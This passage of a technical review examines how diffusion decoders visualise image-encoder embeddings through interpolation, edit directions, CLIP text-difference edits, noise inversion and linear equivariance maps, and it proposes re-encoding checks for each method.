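A diffusion decoder needs starting noise for every frame. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to supply it for unCLIP, the paper's decoder for CLIP image embeddings. One inverts each photograph to recover the noise from which the decoder reproduces it, then interpolates between the two noises as well as the two embeddings, so the path begins and ends at the actual photographs. The other uses the same random noise for every frame, so the first and last frames generally don't match the photographs.

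Interpolating the noise along with the embedding makes it harder to tell which changes come from the embedding. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) compares the effects of the two in a text-to-image generator. Blending two text embeddings turns a cat into a dog, while blending two noises mostly alters the appearance and leaves the meaning fairly constant. Noise recovered from an image can also cause defects. In *NoiseDiffusion* (2024), slerp produced visible artefacts between noises recovered from real photographs, but not between noises recovered from generated images. A strange frame halfway between two photographs may therefore be caused by the noise rather than the encoder.

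### What decoders have drawn

Bordes and colleagues used RCDM to decode points along a straight line between the DINO embeddings of two images, and did the same with Barlow Twins embeddings. They report that the samples combined semantic characteristics of both images. They showed several rows of samples for the same DINO line, each with different noise, so a reader can see which changes recur across rows.

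unCLIP's paths use slerp and one fixed noise per row. Ramesh and colleagues describe the intermediate pictures as natural blends of content and style. Levi and Gilboa are less satisfied, and write that the method often fails to preserve the same individual subject along the path and generates random ones instead. Neither group measured how often this happens.

Li and colleagues interpolated linearly between MoCo v3 projector embeddings and found that the decoded images stayed realistic while their content changed gradually. They concluded that the space is "both smooth and semantically rich". Their preprocessing scales each embedding's 256 numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so every embedding has length 16. The midpoint of two embeddings with cosine similarity 0.2 would have length 12.4, shorter than any embedding the generator was trained on. If Li and colleagues did not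 rescale the interpolated embeddings, the generator can evidently produce realistic images from embeddings of unfamiliar length, which makes the realism weaker evidence about the encoder.

Newer work has produced paths in which position and pose also change continuously. Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*, compress an image into one vector adapted from DINOv2's class token. They freeze the rest of the encoder and train the token together with a decoder, with a penalty

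$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(z, z_{\text{frozen}})\big)$$

that keeps the adapted vector z pointing in nearly the same direction as the original. The penalty does not restrict its length. Along straight paths, objects changed shape and size, appeared, and rotated. The same paths in a public unCLIP model were less coherent.

These pictures are evidence about the adapted encoder. Gui and colleagues adapted the token because the frozen one reconstructed images poorly, so the adaptation may have added some of the spatial detail that changes so smoothly. As a control, they trained an encoder from random initial weights, and it reconstructed pixels more accurately than the adapted DINOv2, with a PSNR of 19.64 decibels against 14.94. But when they trained a second model to generate new vectors in each space, the randomly initialised encoder's space produced far worse images, with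 an FID of 128.54 against 20.75. Accurate reconstruction of real images evidently doesn't make the space between them usable, and DINOv2's pretraining seems to help. Decoding straight paths in both spaces would have tested this more directly.

*FLAT* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) interpolates between codes that can be decoded into either a picture or a caption. Its encoder, built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B, represents an image or a text as up to 256 vectors of 64 numbers each. With longer codes, fine attributes changed gradually along the path, while a single vector gave a coarser blend. Sun and colleagues trained the encoder jointly with both decoders, and trained the picture decoder only on codes of captions. The smooth paths are therefore weak evidence of how an encoder trained on images alone would behave.

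| Work | Encoder and embedding | Path | Noise along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordes and colleagues | DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | Linear | Different for each row |
| Bordes and colleagues | Barlow Twins | Linear | Not stated |
| Ramesh and colleagues | CLIP, trained on image-text pairs | Slerp | Fixed along each row |
| Li and colleagues | MoCo v3, projector | Linear | Not stated |
| Gui and colleagues | DINOv2 class token, fine-tuned | Linear | Not stated |
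| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, trained on image-text pairs with its decoders | Linear | Not stated |

In every case the evidence for smoothness is a small number of example figures. None of the five groups measured it.

### Why a path can look smooth

Li and colleagues favour an interpretation based on the encoder. If the data support is convex between two images, meaning that the straight line between their embeddings stays inside it, every intermediate vector is close to the embedding of some real image, and the decoder only has to produce that image.

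A ResNet-50 backbone averages features over positions, so a collage with a pug on the left and a cup of coffee on the right should have an embedding roughly halfway between those of a pug and a cup of coffee. This reasoning does not apply to a class token or a projector output, because neither is a simple average.

Ramesh and colleagues reduced CLIP embeddings from 1,024 dimensions to 319 with less than 1% error, so the embeddings lie close to a flat subspace. A straight path between two points in that subspace stays within it, but it can still cross a part that contains no image embeddings. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't determine whether the region that image embeddings occupy is convex.

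The smoothness may instead come from the decoder. If no image has the embedding h, the distribution p(x | h) that the decoder is supposed to learn is undefined, and the decoder's output depends on how the network generalises. Small changes in a network's input tend to cause small changes in its output, so with fixed noise and small enough steps, the decoded images will often seem to change continuously even along a path through embeddings that no image has.

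Generators can also interpolate between conditions whose embeddings don't come from an image encoder. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) shows images generated by spherical interpolation (slerp) between the embeddings of two ImageNet classes, with the random input fixed along each row. The model was trained on images with one class label each, so the intermediate images show how it generalizes between labels. Similarly, in *Trajectory Forcing*, Kocabas, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced each DINOv2 patch vector with the average over its image region, and a representation autoencoder's decoder still produced interpretable images. Few if any photographs would produce such uniform grids, so these vectors were probably outside the data support.

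Decoding every frame from the same noise also adds continuity. The frames then tend to share features that the embedding doesn't specify, such as the layout of the background, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the encoder captured them.

### Re-encoding each frame

These explanations predict different results when the frames go back through the encoder. For an encoder f and a decoder D with noise ε, the error at each point of the path is

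$$r(s) = \big\|\,f(D(z_s, \varepsilon)) - z_s\,\big\|$$

It also helps to record how far each frame has moved from the first embedding towards the second:

$$p(s) = \frac{\big(f(D(z_s,\varepsilon)) - z_0\big)\cdot(z_1 - z_0)}{\|z_1 - z_0\|^2}$$

This quantity is 0 at z₀ and 1 at z₁. An analyst would plot both against s, averaging over many noise samples and many pairs of images.

If real images occupy the whole path and the decoder is accurate, r stays about as low in the middle as at the ends, and p rises in step with s. If there are no real images in the middle of the path, r rises there even though the decoder still produces pictures that look fine. To test the effect of the noise, the analyst can decode the path again with new noise for every frame. If the composition now changes from frame to frame while r stays the same, the shared noise was what kept the composition continuous.

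The error r should be judged against the distance from the interpolated embedding to the original embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 with cosine 0.2, the linear midpoint is 0.63 from each end, so an error of 0.63 is no better than redrawing one of the original images. If the encoder normalises its output, every re-encoded frame has length 1, but the linear midpoint has length 0.77, so r cannot fall below 0.23 even when the direction is perfect. Measuring angles or using slerp avoids this.

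A low error midway between the two embeddings shows that some image has the requested embedding, but that image may be a hybrid that would not occur in a photograph. Searching a large photograph collection for the nearest embedding would show whether real images occur there. A high error is also ambiguous, because an image with the requested embedding may exist even if the decoder failed to produce it.

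None of the five groups reports this test for its paths. Bordes and colleagues re-encoded only samples generated from unedited embeddings. *There and Back Again* measures the quality of interpolated images with FID. But FID scores whole sets of images, so it would not penalise a decoder that drew an ordinary dog at every point between a dog and a cup of coffee.

### Two images with nothing in common

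Interpolating between two golden retrievers is an easy test because any convincing image of a retriever is an acceptable midpoint. Bordes and colleagues also used Barlow Twins embeddings to interpolate between a pug and an espresso. This pair is harder because no ordinary photograph is an obvious midpoint, so the result depends much more on the shape of the embedding space.

The midpoint may decode to a hybrid. If the hybrid re-encodes close to the midpoint, the encoder can output embeddings in that region, although real photographs may not have embeddings there. A hybrid showing a pug next to a cup suggests that the embedding roughly adds up the contents of the picture, as an average over positions would. A cup with a pug's face suggests that the decoder has combined properties of both images in one object, either because the embedding doesn't record which property belongs to which object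 or because the decoder doesn't use that information.

Sun and colleagues' captions show this kind of mixture. When they interpolated from a red sports car in a city street to a blue sailboat on the ocean, the caption first kept the red sports car but mentioned a bright blue ocean road. The next frame's caption was "A blue sports boat on water", and later ones described a blue boat and then a sailboat. The setting began to change before the vehicle did, and the word "sports" remained after the car had become a boat. This suggests that the code stores these properties partly separately. But a caption decoder can only output whole words, so the switch from car to boat doesn't prove that the code changes abruptly there.

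A jump in the pictures is easier to interpret if p jumps too. Suppose the decoder draws a pug for the first half of the path and an espresso for the second, while p stays near 0 and then jumps to nearly 1. One would expect this if the two classes form separate clusters with a gap between them and the decoder draws the nearest familiar image. Decoding the midpoint with different noises is a further check. If some give a pug and others an espresso, the noise determines which cluster the image resembles, and a single row of frames would not show this. A change that only looks sudden is weaker evidence because equal steps along a path need not look equally large, as *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* warns.

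The midpoint can also decode to an image unlike either original, such as a different animal or a generic indoor scene. If that image re-encodes close to the midpoint, the straight path passes through a region where the encoder places other images. A path that gradually changes the first image into the second, if one exists, would have to curve around that region.

In CLIP, a generic scene could result from the off-centre shell. Levi and Gilboa found that the embeddings of common scenes are closer in direction to the mean embedding than those of unusual scenes. In the right-angled example above, each original embedding has a cosine of 0.69 with the mean, but their midpoint has a cosine of 0.80, whether the path is a straight line or an arc. Blending two distinctive photographs therefore moves the embedding towards the embeddings of commonplace photographs. This might explain some of the random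 subjects that Levi and Gilboa noticed in unCLIP's paths, though nobody has tested it.

Curvature and gaps between clusters can both raise the error at a midpoint. On a sphere of radius 1, the straight midpoint lies 1 − cos(θ/2) below the surface, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings, so error caused by curvature should grow steadily with θ. Error caused by gaps should be larger for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class at the same angle. Testing this would take many same-class and different-class pairs matched by angle.

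## Finding a direction and moving along it

Interpolating between two images changes every property that differs between them. To change a single property, such as whether a street is wet, an analyst finds a direction v for that property, adds a multiple of it to the image's embedding z, and decodes z + αv. Each way of finding v tends to give a direction that also changes other properties.

### Four ways to choose an edit

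The most direct method compares two groups of images and takes the difference between their mean embeddings:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} f(x)$$

Here A contains images with the property and B images without it, so someone has to label the images. The method assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike on average, because any other difference between them also becomes part of v. Bender and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Moving an embedding along the direction from non-blond to blond faces would therefore change all three.

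When Bender and colleagues have labels for several properties, they fit all the directions together and require them to be at right angles, a technique called orthogonal Procrustes. For a single yes-or-no property, this gives the mean difference, scaled to length 1. Requiring right angles reduces overlap between the directions, but it would distort the result if the encoder represents properties such as blond hair and make-up along similar directions.

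With one image in each group, the method becomes arithmetic on the embeddings of three images. Bordes and colleagues subtracted one image's embedding from another's, added the difference to a third, and used RCDM to draw the third image with a different background. Sun and colleagues did the same with FLAT codes. Subtracting a sunrise and adding a full moon at night changed the sky but kept the surrounding scene, and the decoded caption described a lighthouse under a full moon. These are selected examples. Any two photographs differ in many ways, and a direction from a single pair contains all these differences.

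Encoders such as CLIP offer a second method, which needs no labelled images. If g is the text encoder, t describes the current image and t′ describes the desired one, the direction is

$$v = \frac{g(t') - g(t)}{\|g(t') - g(t)\|}$$

Taking a direction from captions assumes that changing a caption moves its text embedding in the same direction as the matching change to the scene moves the image embedding. Captions supervised the encoder's training, so the method still depends on human descriptions. It also cannot be used with DINO or MAE, which have no text encoder.

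Principal components require neither labels nor text. The first component is the direction along which a set of embeddings varies most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (z_i - \bar z)\big)^2$$

where z̄ is the mean embedding. Each later component maximises the same sum at right angles to the earlier ones. A person then has to decode edits along each component to find out what it changes. The method works best if each property accounts for a lot of variance and has a component of its own.

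Bender and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of a square, with an encoder trained to predict the square's brightness, the background's brightness and the square's two coordinates. Even in this easy case, only two of the first four components each changed a single property. The first changed the square's brightness and the fourth changed the background's, but the second and third each mixed horizontal and vertical position. When two properties vary by about the same amount, every direction in their plane accounts for about the same variance, so variance doesn't distinguish the two directions a person would choose from the others.

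The fourth method overwrites a chosen set M of the embedding's coordinates:

$$z'_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } j \in M \\ z_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new values a can be zeros or come from another image. If an automatic rule selects M, the method needs no labels. The method assumes that the encoder stores the property in individual coordinates rather than along directions that mix many of them. The change z′ − z depends on the image, so the method doesn't use a fixed direction.

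Linear probes and sparse autoencoders supply directions too, and an analyst can apply them with the same formula, z + αv.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs only three numbers, and we have two photographs of dry streets and two of wet ones. The mean embeddings are (3, 1, 1) for the dry streets and (3, 5, 4) for the wet ones. Their difference is (0, 4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0, 0.8, 0.6). An image with embedding z has a score of z · v along this direction.

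| Image | Embedding | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| Dry street 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Dry street 2 | (4, 1, 2) | 2.0 |
| Wet street 1 | (2, 5, 3) | 5.8 |
| Wet street 2 | (4, 5, 5) | 7.0 |
| New photograph of a dry street | (5, 1, 2) | 2.0 |
| The same embedding after adding 5v | (5, 5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Decoded picture, passed through the encoder | (5, 4, 3.5) | 5.3 |

With α = 5, the edit adds the full difference between the groups and raises the new photograph's score from 2.0 to 7.0, which is still within the range of the wet streets. In this made-up case, decoding the edited embedding into a picture and re-encoding that picture gives a score of 5.3, so the embedding moved 3.3 units along v, or 66% of the requested distance. It also moved an unrequested 0.6 units at right angles to v.

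Suppose both wet photographs were night scenes and the third coordinate tracks darkness. The edit would then make the street darker as well as wetter. Overwriting only the second coordinate with 5 would give (5, 5, 2), a wet street in the original light, but this works only because the imaginary encoder keeps the two properties on separate coordinates and we know which is which. Principal components wouldn't help, because the first component of the four labelled embeddings is about (0.12, 0.74, 0.67), which has a cosine of 0.99 with v and mixes wetness and darkness in much the same way.

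### Clothes without the dog

The experiment with the clothed dog, from the beginning of the report, overwrote coordinates of a SimCLR backbone embedding. To choose them, Bordes and colleagues counted how many of the dog's nearest neighbours had a non-zero value in each coordinate:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[h^{(i)}_j \neq 0\big]$$

where h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the embedding of neighbour i. Zeros are meaningful in this network because its last layer replaces negative values with zero before averaging over positions. A coordinate is therefore zero only if its feature was inactive everywhere in the image.

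Setting the coordinates with the highest counts to zero left only clothes in the decoded pictures, and replacing their values with those from an unclothed dog produced that dog wearing clothes. Applying the same rule to another photograph of a dog removed the background and kept the dog, which appeared against many unnatural backgrounds. Copying in the values from another image gave the dog that image's background, but also a new pose. When Bordes and colleagues instead masked the least common non-zero coordinates, the background stayed fixed and the dog's breed changed slightly from sample to sample. They do not name the encoder for these additional examples.

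The rule evidently finds whatever an image shares with its neighbours, which included the animal for the clothed dog but was mostly the background for the other dog. The experiments therefore don't identify one set of coordinates for objects and another for backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues claim only that the encoder separates the two "locally", meaning near a given image. Their pictures support this for the images they chose, though the change of pose suggests that the separation isn't clean even in those.

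We would also need to know how a random mask of the same size performs. If the mask covers most of the active coordinates, copying in another dog's values replaces most of the embedding, so we would expect the other dog to appear. The clothes are more informative, because they must depend on the coordinates that the edit didn't change. But an embedding with so many zeros may be unlike those of real images, and RCDM was trained on ImageNet, which has several classes of clothing, so it may generate clothes even when the embedding contains only weak evidence of them.

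A stronger test would choose one mask using some photographs and apply it to others, with a segmentation model measuring how much the object and the background changed. If one mask worked for many unrelated images, that would be evidence that object and background have separate coordinates throughout the space, which a rule that computes a new mask for each image can't provide.

### Editing a photograph with two captions

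Ramesh and colleagues used differences between text embeddings to edit photographs with unCLIP. They computed the direction v from a caption of the current photograph and a caption of the desired one, then rotated the photograph's CLIP embedding towards it:

$$z_\theta = \mathrm{slerp}(z, v, \theta)$$

They increased θ from 0 to a maximum, usually between 0.25 and 0.50. In their examples, a winter landscape became an autumn one, an adult lion became a cub, a Victorian house became a modern one, and a photograph of a cat became an anime drawing.

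These edits are large. If z and v have length 1 and are at right angles, θ = 0.25 rotates the embedding by 22.5°, which is the same as adding 0.41v and rescaling the result to length 1. At θ = 0.50 the rotation is 45°, the same as adding v and rescaling, and the edited embedding has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Levi and Gilboa's measurements of CLIP imply a cosine of about 0.47, or an angle of 62°, between two unrelated photographs, so the strongest edits may cover most of the angle between one photograph and an unrelated one. Ramesh and colleagues wanted each edit to start from the given photograph, so they also recovered its noise and kept it fixed, which probably helped to preserve the composition.

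Four examples don't show how often the method works. Ramesh and colleagues also found that unCLIP often assigns properties to the wrong objects. When they decoded the embeddings of images with two coloured objects, the colours were sometimes swapped. They suggest that CLIP's embedding does not explicitly link properties to objects, though the decoder could also be responsible. Either way, a direction from "a red cube" to "a green cube" may recolour something else in the scene.

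### Why text can move an image embedding

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, so it is not obvious that a direction between two texts should mean anything for an image. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, described this separation, which they call the modality gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) measures it as the distance between the mean embeddings of the two groups:

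$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(t_i)$$

The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings was 0.82 in two sizes of the model, measured on embeddings of length 1 from COCO photographs and their captions. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a linear classifier told the two kinds of CLIP embedding apart with 100% accuracy.

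Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' initialization and the training loss. Before training, each encoder maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and the two cones don't overlap. The loss then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes more of the gap to the loss, because a gap still appeared in a simulation that eliminated the other suspected causes. The temperature used in the loss also affects the gap's size. *Cross the Gap* reports that fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1 reduced the gap to 0.007, while fine-tuning at 0.01 left it at 0.88.

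A constant gap would cancel when we subtract one text embedding from another. Suppose photograph x has caption t, and write

$$f(x) = g(t) + \Delta + r$$

where r is whatever the constant gap leaves unexplained. If x′ is the same scene after the desired change and t′ is its caption, then

$$g(t') - g(t) = f(x') - f(x) - (r' - r)$$

The gap has disappeared, and the text difference equals the image difference apart from r′ − r.

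The remainder r is typically slightly longer than the gap itself. A photograph and its caption often have a cosine of about 0.3 in CLIP, so their squared distance is about 1.4. The gap accounts for 0.82², or 0.67, of this, which leaves r with a length of about 0.85. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also warns that image and text embeddings can remain misaligned even when their means coincide. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) adjusts each dimension's spread as well as its mean, then adds noise during training to allow for the remaining mismatch.

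However, using text differences only requires r to stay roughly the same when the property changes. Much of r probably represents details that the caption omits, such as the exact arrangement of a room. Those details largely cancel too if x and x′ share them. To test this, one could photograph the same scenes before and after a change and compare each image difference with the corresponding text difference.

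Shared directions also have some theoretical support. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) proves that, once training has fully minimised a loss of CLIP's type, a linear classifier learned from image embeddings also works on text embeddings despite the gap. Real training only approximates that minimum. *IsoCLIP* (2026) also points out that CLIP's loss aligns images with texts without encouraging similarity among images. The loss therefore doesn't directly require the shift between two images to match the shift between their captions.

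The way CLIP scores captions also makes one apparent test of the edit worthless. CLIP measures the match between an image and a text by the dot product of their embeddings. Moving z by αv changes the score of the new caption relative to the old one by

$$\alpha v \cdot \big(g(t') - g(t)\big) = \alpha\,\|g(t') - g(t)\|$$

which is positive for every image and every pair of different captions. The edited embedding will always match the new caption better relative to the old one, even if no image could have that embedding. A useful test has to score the decoded picture, preferably with a model other than the CLIP encoder that supplied the direction.

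Cancellation can't fully explain unCLIP's edits either. Ramesh and colleagues report that replacing the original caption with "a photo", or leaving it out, also worked well. When the caption is left out, nothing cancels the gap, and v points towards the region of text embeddings. The decoder must tolerate some of this shift. When they fed text embeddings instead of image embeddings to a small version of the decoder, it still produced reasonable pictures, though with a worse FID (16.55, compared with 7.99 when another network first converted the captions into image embeddings). Some successful text edits may therefore depend as much on the decoder tolerating the shift as on matching directions in CLIP.

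### Removing components, and an apple labelled "iPod"

Ramesh and colleagues also used principal components to remove detail from CLIP embeddings. Keeping the first k components gives

$$z^{(k)} = \bar z + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(v_j \cdot (z - \bar z)\big)\,v_j$$

A handful of photographs were decoded using k components, with k increasing from 20 to 320 and the same noise throughout. The early components were enough to show the broad types of object in a scene, and later ones added shape and detail. For one photograph, the first decoded images suggested food and perhaps a container, while later ones showed tomatoes and a bottle.

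This suggests that broad categories account for much of the variation among CLIP's embeddings, which is plausible for an encoder trained on captions. DINO might order its components differently. But removing components also moves an embedding closer to the mean, and the decoder may produce a generic scene for that reason alone. A control would keep all the components but shrink z − z̄ to the length it has after components are removed. If those pictures looked equally generic, the loss of particular components would not explain the change. The number of components needed is partly specific to this model, because Ramesh and colleagues trained CLIP with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method they found greatly reduced the number of dimensions its embeddings occupy.

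Their most striking result came from decoding the unedited embedding of a photograph of a green apple with a label reading "iPod". Among three captions, CLIP assigned 99.98% probability to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet the decoder usually produced images of apples from this embedding and never produced an iPod.

The two results are compatible because the probabilities exaggerate small differences. CLIP multiplies cosines by a learned factor, typically about 100, before converting them to probabilities. At 100, odds of 5,000 to 1 require a difference of only 0.085 in cosine. The embedding can therefore contain plenty of information about the apple even though the written word determines the label. A decoder that had learned its task well should draw an apple here, since the embedding came from a picture of one. So a classifier's answer can be a poor guide to what an embedding contains,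 and a reader couldn't tell from the decoded apple that CLIP would call the picture an iPod.

### Holding the rest of the picture still

The simplest way to keep the decoder's noise from changing the picture is to decode the original and edited embeddings from the same random noise. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, this means reusing one starting image of noise. The DDPM sampler adds new noise at every step, so the analyst has to reuse that noise too.

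As with interpolation, the "before" picture is then a new sample, not the actual photograph. The layout can also change. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023) reused all the DDPM noise that had produced an image, changed only the text prompt, and found that the structure of the image changed.

DDIM inversion starts from the actual photograph and runs the deterministic sampler backwards to find noise that reproduces it. Let ᾱ_t be the proportion of the signal's variance that remains at step t, y_t = x_t/√ᾱ_t the rescaled noisy image, and s_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) the ratio of noise to signal. In the form used by Bender and colleagues, each step is then

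$$y_{t+1} = y_t + (s_{t+1} - s_t)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z)$$

where ε_θ is the decoder's noise prediction. The analyst then runs the sampler forwards from the recovered noise with the edited embedding z′. Ramesh and colleagues describe the embedding and the noise as a two-part code, in which the embedding holds what CLIP captures and the noise holds everything else needed to reconstruct the photograph.

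The inversion is approximate because reversing a step exactly would require the noise prediction for the next, noisier image. The procedure has not yet computed that image, so it uses the prediction for the current one. The errors accumulate, and Bender and colleagues found that they smooth the picture and remove fine detail. According to Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, the method becomes accurate only with many steps, such as 1,000, and guidance often turns its small errors into noticeable deviations.

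Edit-friendly DDPM inversion, which Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues introduced, reconstructs the photograph exactly apart from rounding errors. It first creates a noisy version of the photograph x₀ for every step, each with its own independent noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_t$$

It then calculates the noise that the sampler would have to add at each step to get from one of these images to the next:

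$$n_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_t(x_t, z)}{\sigma_t}$$

Here μ_t is the decoder's prediction for the next image and σ_t is the usual noise level. Replaying the stored noise n_t with the original embedding reproduces the photograph, and using z′ instead gives the edited picture.

The stored values have a higher variance than ordinary noise, and values from consecutive steps are negatively correlated. They also contain a strong imprint of the photograph. When Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues shifted all the stored noise sideways by up to 16 pixels, the picture shifted with it and kept its structure. Doing the same with ordinary DDPM noise destroyed the structure. Adding their inversion to an existing text-based editing method kept pictures closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.27 instead of 0.35, while the edits matched the requested class equally often.

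However, the imprint can weaken the edit. Bender and colleagues used this inversion with a decoder for CLIP embeddings and found that, at full strength, the inverted image was almost sufficient by itself and the change in the embedding had little effect. Starting from a less complete inversion gives the embedding more influence but preserves less of the photograph. Guidance can also amplify the edit. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues skipped the first 36 of 100 sampling steps, starting from a partly noisy version of the photograph instead of pure noise. Skipping more steps keeps the result closer to the original.

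Exact reconstruction does not always make edits more effective. Bender and colleagues measured how often their edited images changed a classifier's decision. For faces, with a CLIP encoder, this happened 53.0% of the time with edit-friendly inversion and 44.5% with DDIM inversion. For the synthetic squares, DDIM inversion had the higher rate, 55.2% against 50.5%.

### How inversion can make an edit look cleaner

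Subtracting the original sequence of images from the edited one shows what the stored noise does. Since both sequences use the same n_t, it cancels:

$$x'_{t-1} - x_{t-1} = \mu_t(x'_t, z') - \mu_t(x_t, z)$$

The edited picture therefore differs from the photograph only where the decoder's predictions change. Late in sampling, x_t already shows most of the photograph, so the decoder can predict the next image with little information from the embedding. The edit can't easily change anything that the noisy images already determine.

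Suppose a direction for blond hair also includes make-up and a change of background. New samples from the edited embedding might show all three changes. If the edit starts from an inverted photograph, perhaps only the hair changes, because the noisy images already contain the original background and much of the face. That result would look like a clean edit, even though the embedding moved in exactly the same way as it did for the new samples. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that how information is split between the embedding and the inverted noise is an empirical question, and that the two are not guaranteed to hold separate information.

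Re-encoding the clean-looking picture does not fully solve the problem, because the noise also kept the background fixed in that picture. A better check is to decode both z and z′ from the same large set of random noises, without inverting anything. If the backgrounds differ consistently between the two sets, the direction affects the background as well as the hair. An analyst who also has a unit-length direction u for make-up can calculate the overlap without a decoder. The edit changes the make-up score by αu · v, even if the inverted photograph shows no change in make-up.

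## Linear maps that reproduce a change to the image

Adding a fixed direction shifts every image's embedding by the same amount, which can't reproduce some changes to an image. For example, swapping the red and blue channels turns a red apple blue and a blue car red, so the embeddings of photos of the two should move differently. Multiplying by a matrix allows this because the effect depends on the embedding being multiplied. If every image undergoes the same change, does one fixed matrix map the original embeddings to the new ones?

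### Equivariance

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call an encoder f equivariant with a change g if there is a map M such that

$$f(g(x)) \approx M f(x)$$

for every image x. Invariance is the special case in which M is the identity, so the embedding stays the same when the image changes. An embedding that was fully invariant to colour changes would satisfy the equation, but no edit to it could control the colour.

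Adding a constant vector, f(g(x)) = f(x) + v, is a different special case, but it can't reproduce the colour swap. Swapping the channels twice restores the original image, so adding v twice would have to restore the original embedding, which requires v to be zero.

The existence of some map M shows very little, because if an encoder lost no information, one could always recover the image from its embedding, change the image and encode it again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore want M to be simple, for example linear, and the same for all images. They fitted such maps for HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly, because even a small grid of HOG features needed about a million coefficients. Maps with few non-zero coefficients did much better.

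### Fitting a matrix to the colour swap

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* applies this idea to SigLIP 2, which was trained on image-text pairs and with self-supervised objectives. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 COCO photographs, swapped the red and blue channels of each, and encoded both versions. For each patch position, they paired the vector f from the original with the vector f* from the swapped image, and looked for one matrix Q that would turn every f into its f*.

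The fitting method, orthogonal Procrustes, considers only matrices that preserve lengths and angles:

$$Q = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_i \|Q f_i - f_i^*\|^2$$

If the singular value decomposition of the sum of f*fᵀ over all pairs is UΣVᵀ, then the solution is Q = UVᵀ. Because Q is the same at every position, overfitting is much less of a risk than with HOG. At a resolution of 224 pixels, 1,024 images provide about 200,000 pairs of 768-dimensional vectors, while Q has only 589,824 entries.

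Swapping twice restores the original image, so Q should also satisfy Q² = I. Together with orthogonality, this makes Q symmetric, and Allakhverdov and colleagues adjusted the fitted matrix accordingly. For new photographs, they multiplied each patch vector by Q and decoded the grid with their reconstructor. The results looked nearly identical to reconstructions from the embeddings of the pixel-swapped photographs. Both sets of pictures contain the reconstructor's blur, so the comparison isolates the effect of Q.

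They also tried a version without the symmetry requirement and an ordinary linear regression without any constraints. All three gave similar pictures.

### What the swap reverses

In colour space, the swap is a 3 by 3 matrix acting on the red, green and blue values of a pixel:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of S is a colour vector that S only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) have eigenvalue 1, because the swap leaves them unchanged. The vector (1, 0, −1), which represents the difference between red and blue, has eigenvalue −1. The orange (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) is the sum of a grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and a red-blue difference, (0.4, 0, −0.4). The swap keeps the grey and reverses the difference, which gives the blue (0.1, 0.5, 0.9).

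The same decomposition works for patch vectors. With a symmetric orthogonal Q, every patch vector f splits into two parts at right angles:

$$f_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + Qf), \qquad f_- = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - Qf)$$

Q keeps f₊ and changes f₋ to −f₋, so f₋ contains what the swap reverses. A greyscale photograph is the same after the swap, so its patch vectors should have almost no f₋, which could be checked. Another test would be to delete f₋ from a colour photograph's embedding and decode the rest. If the decoded image lost only the contrast between red and blue, f₋ would contain little else. It may well contain more, because swapping the channels of a daytime sky makes it orange, and an encoder trained on captions may encode the result as a sunset.

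The fully constrained matrix can only have eigenvalues of 1 or −1, so finding them is no evidence about SigLIP 2. A matrix constrained only to be orthogonal can have any complex eigenvalues of magnitude 1, and one fitted by ordinary regression can have any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of these two matrices also clustered near 1 and −1, which is better evidence because the fitting procedure did not require either matrix to be its own inverse.

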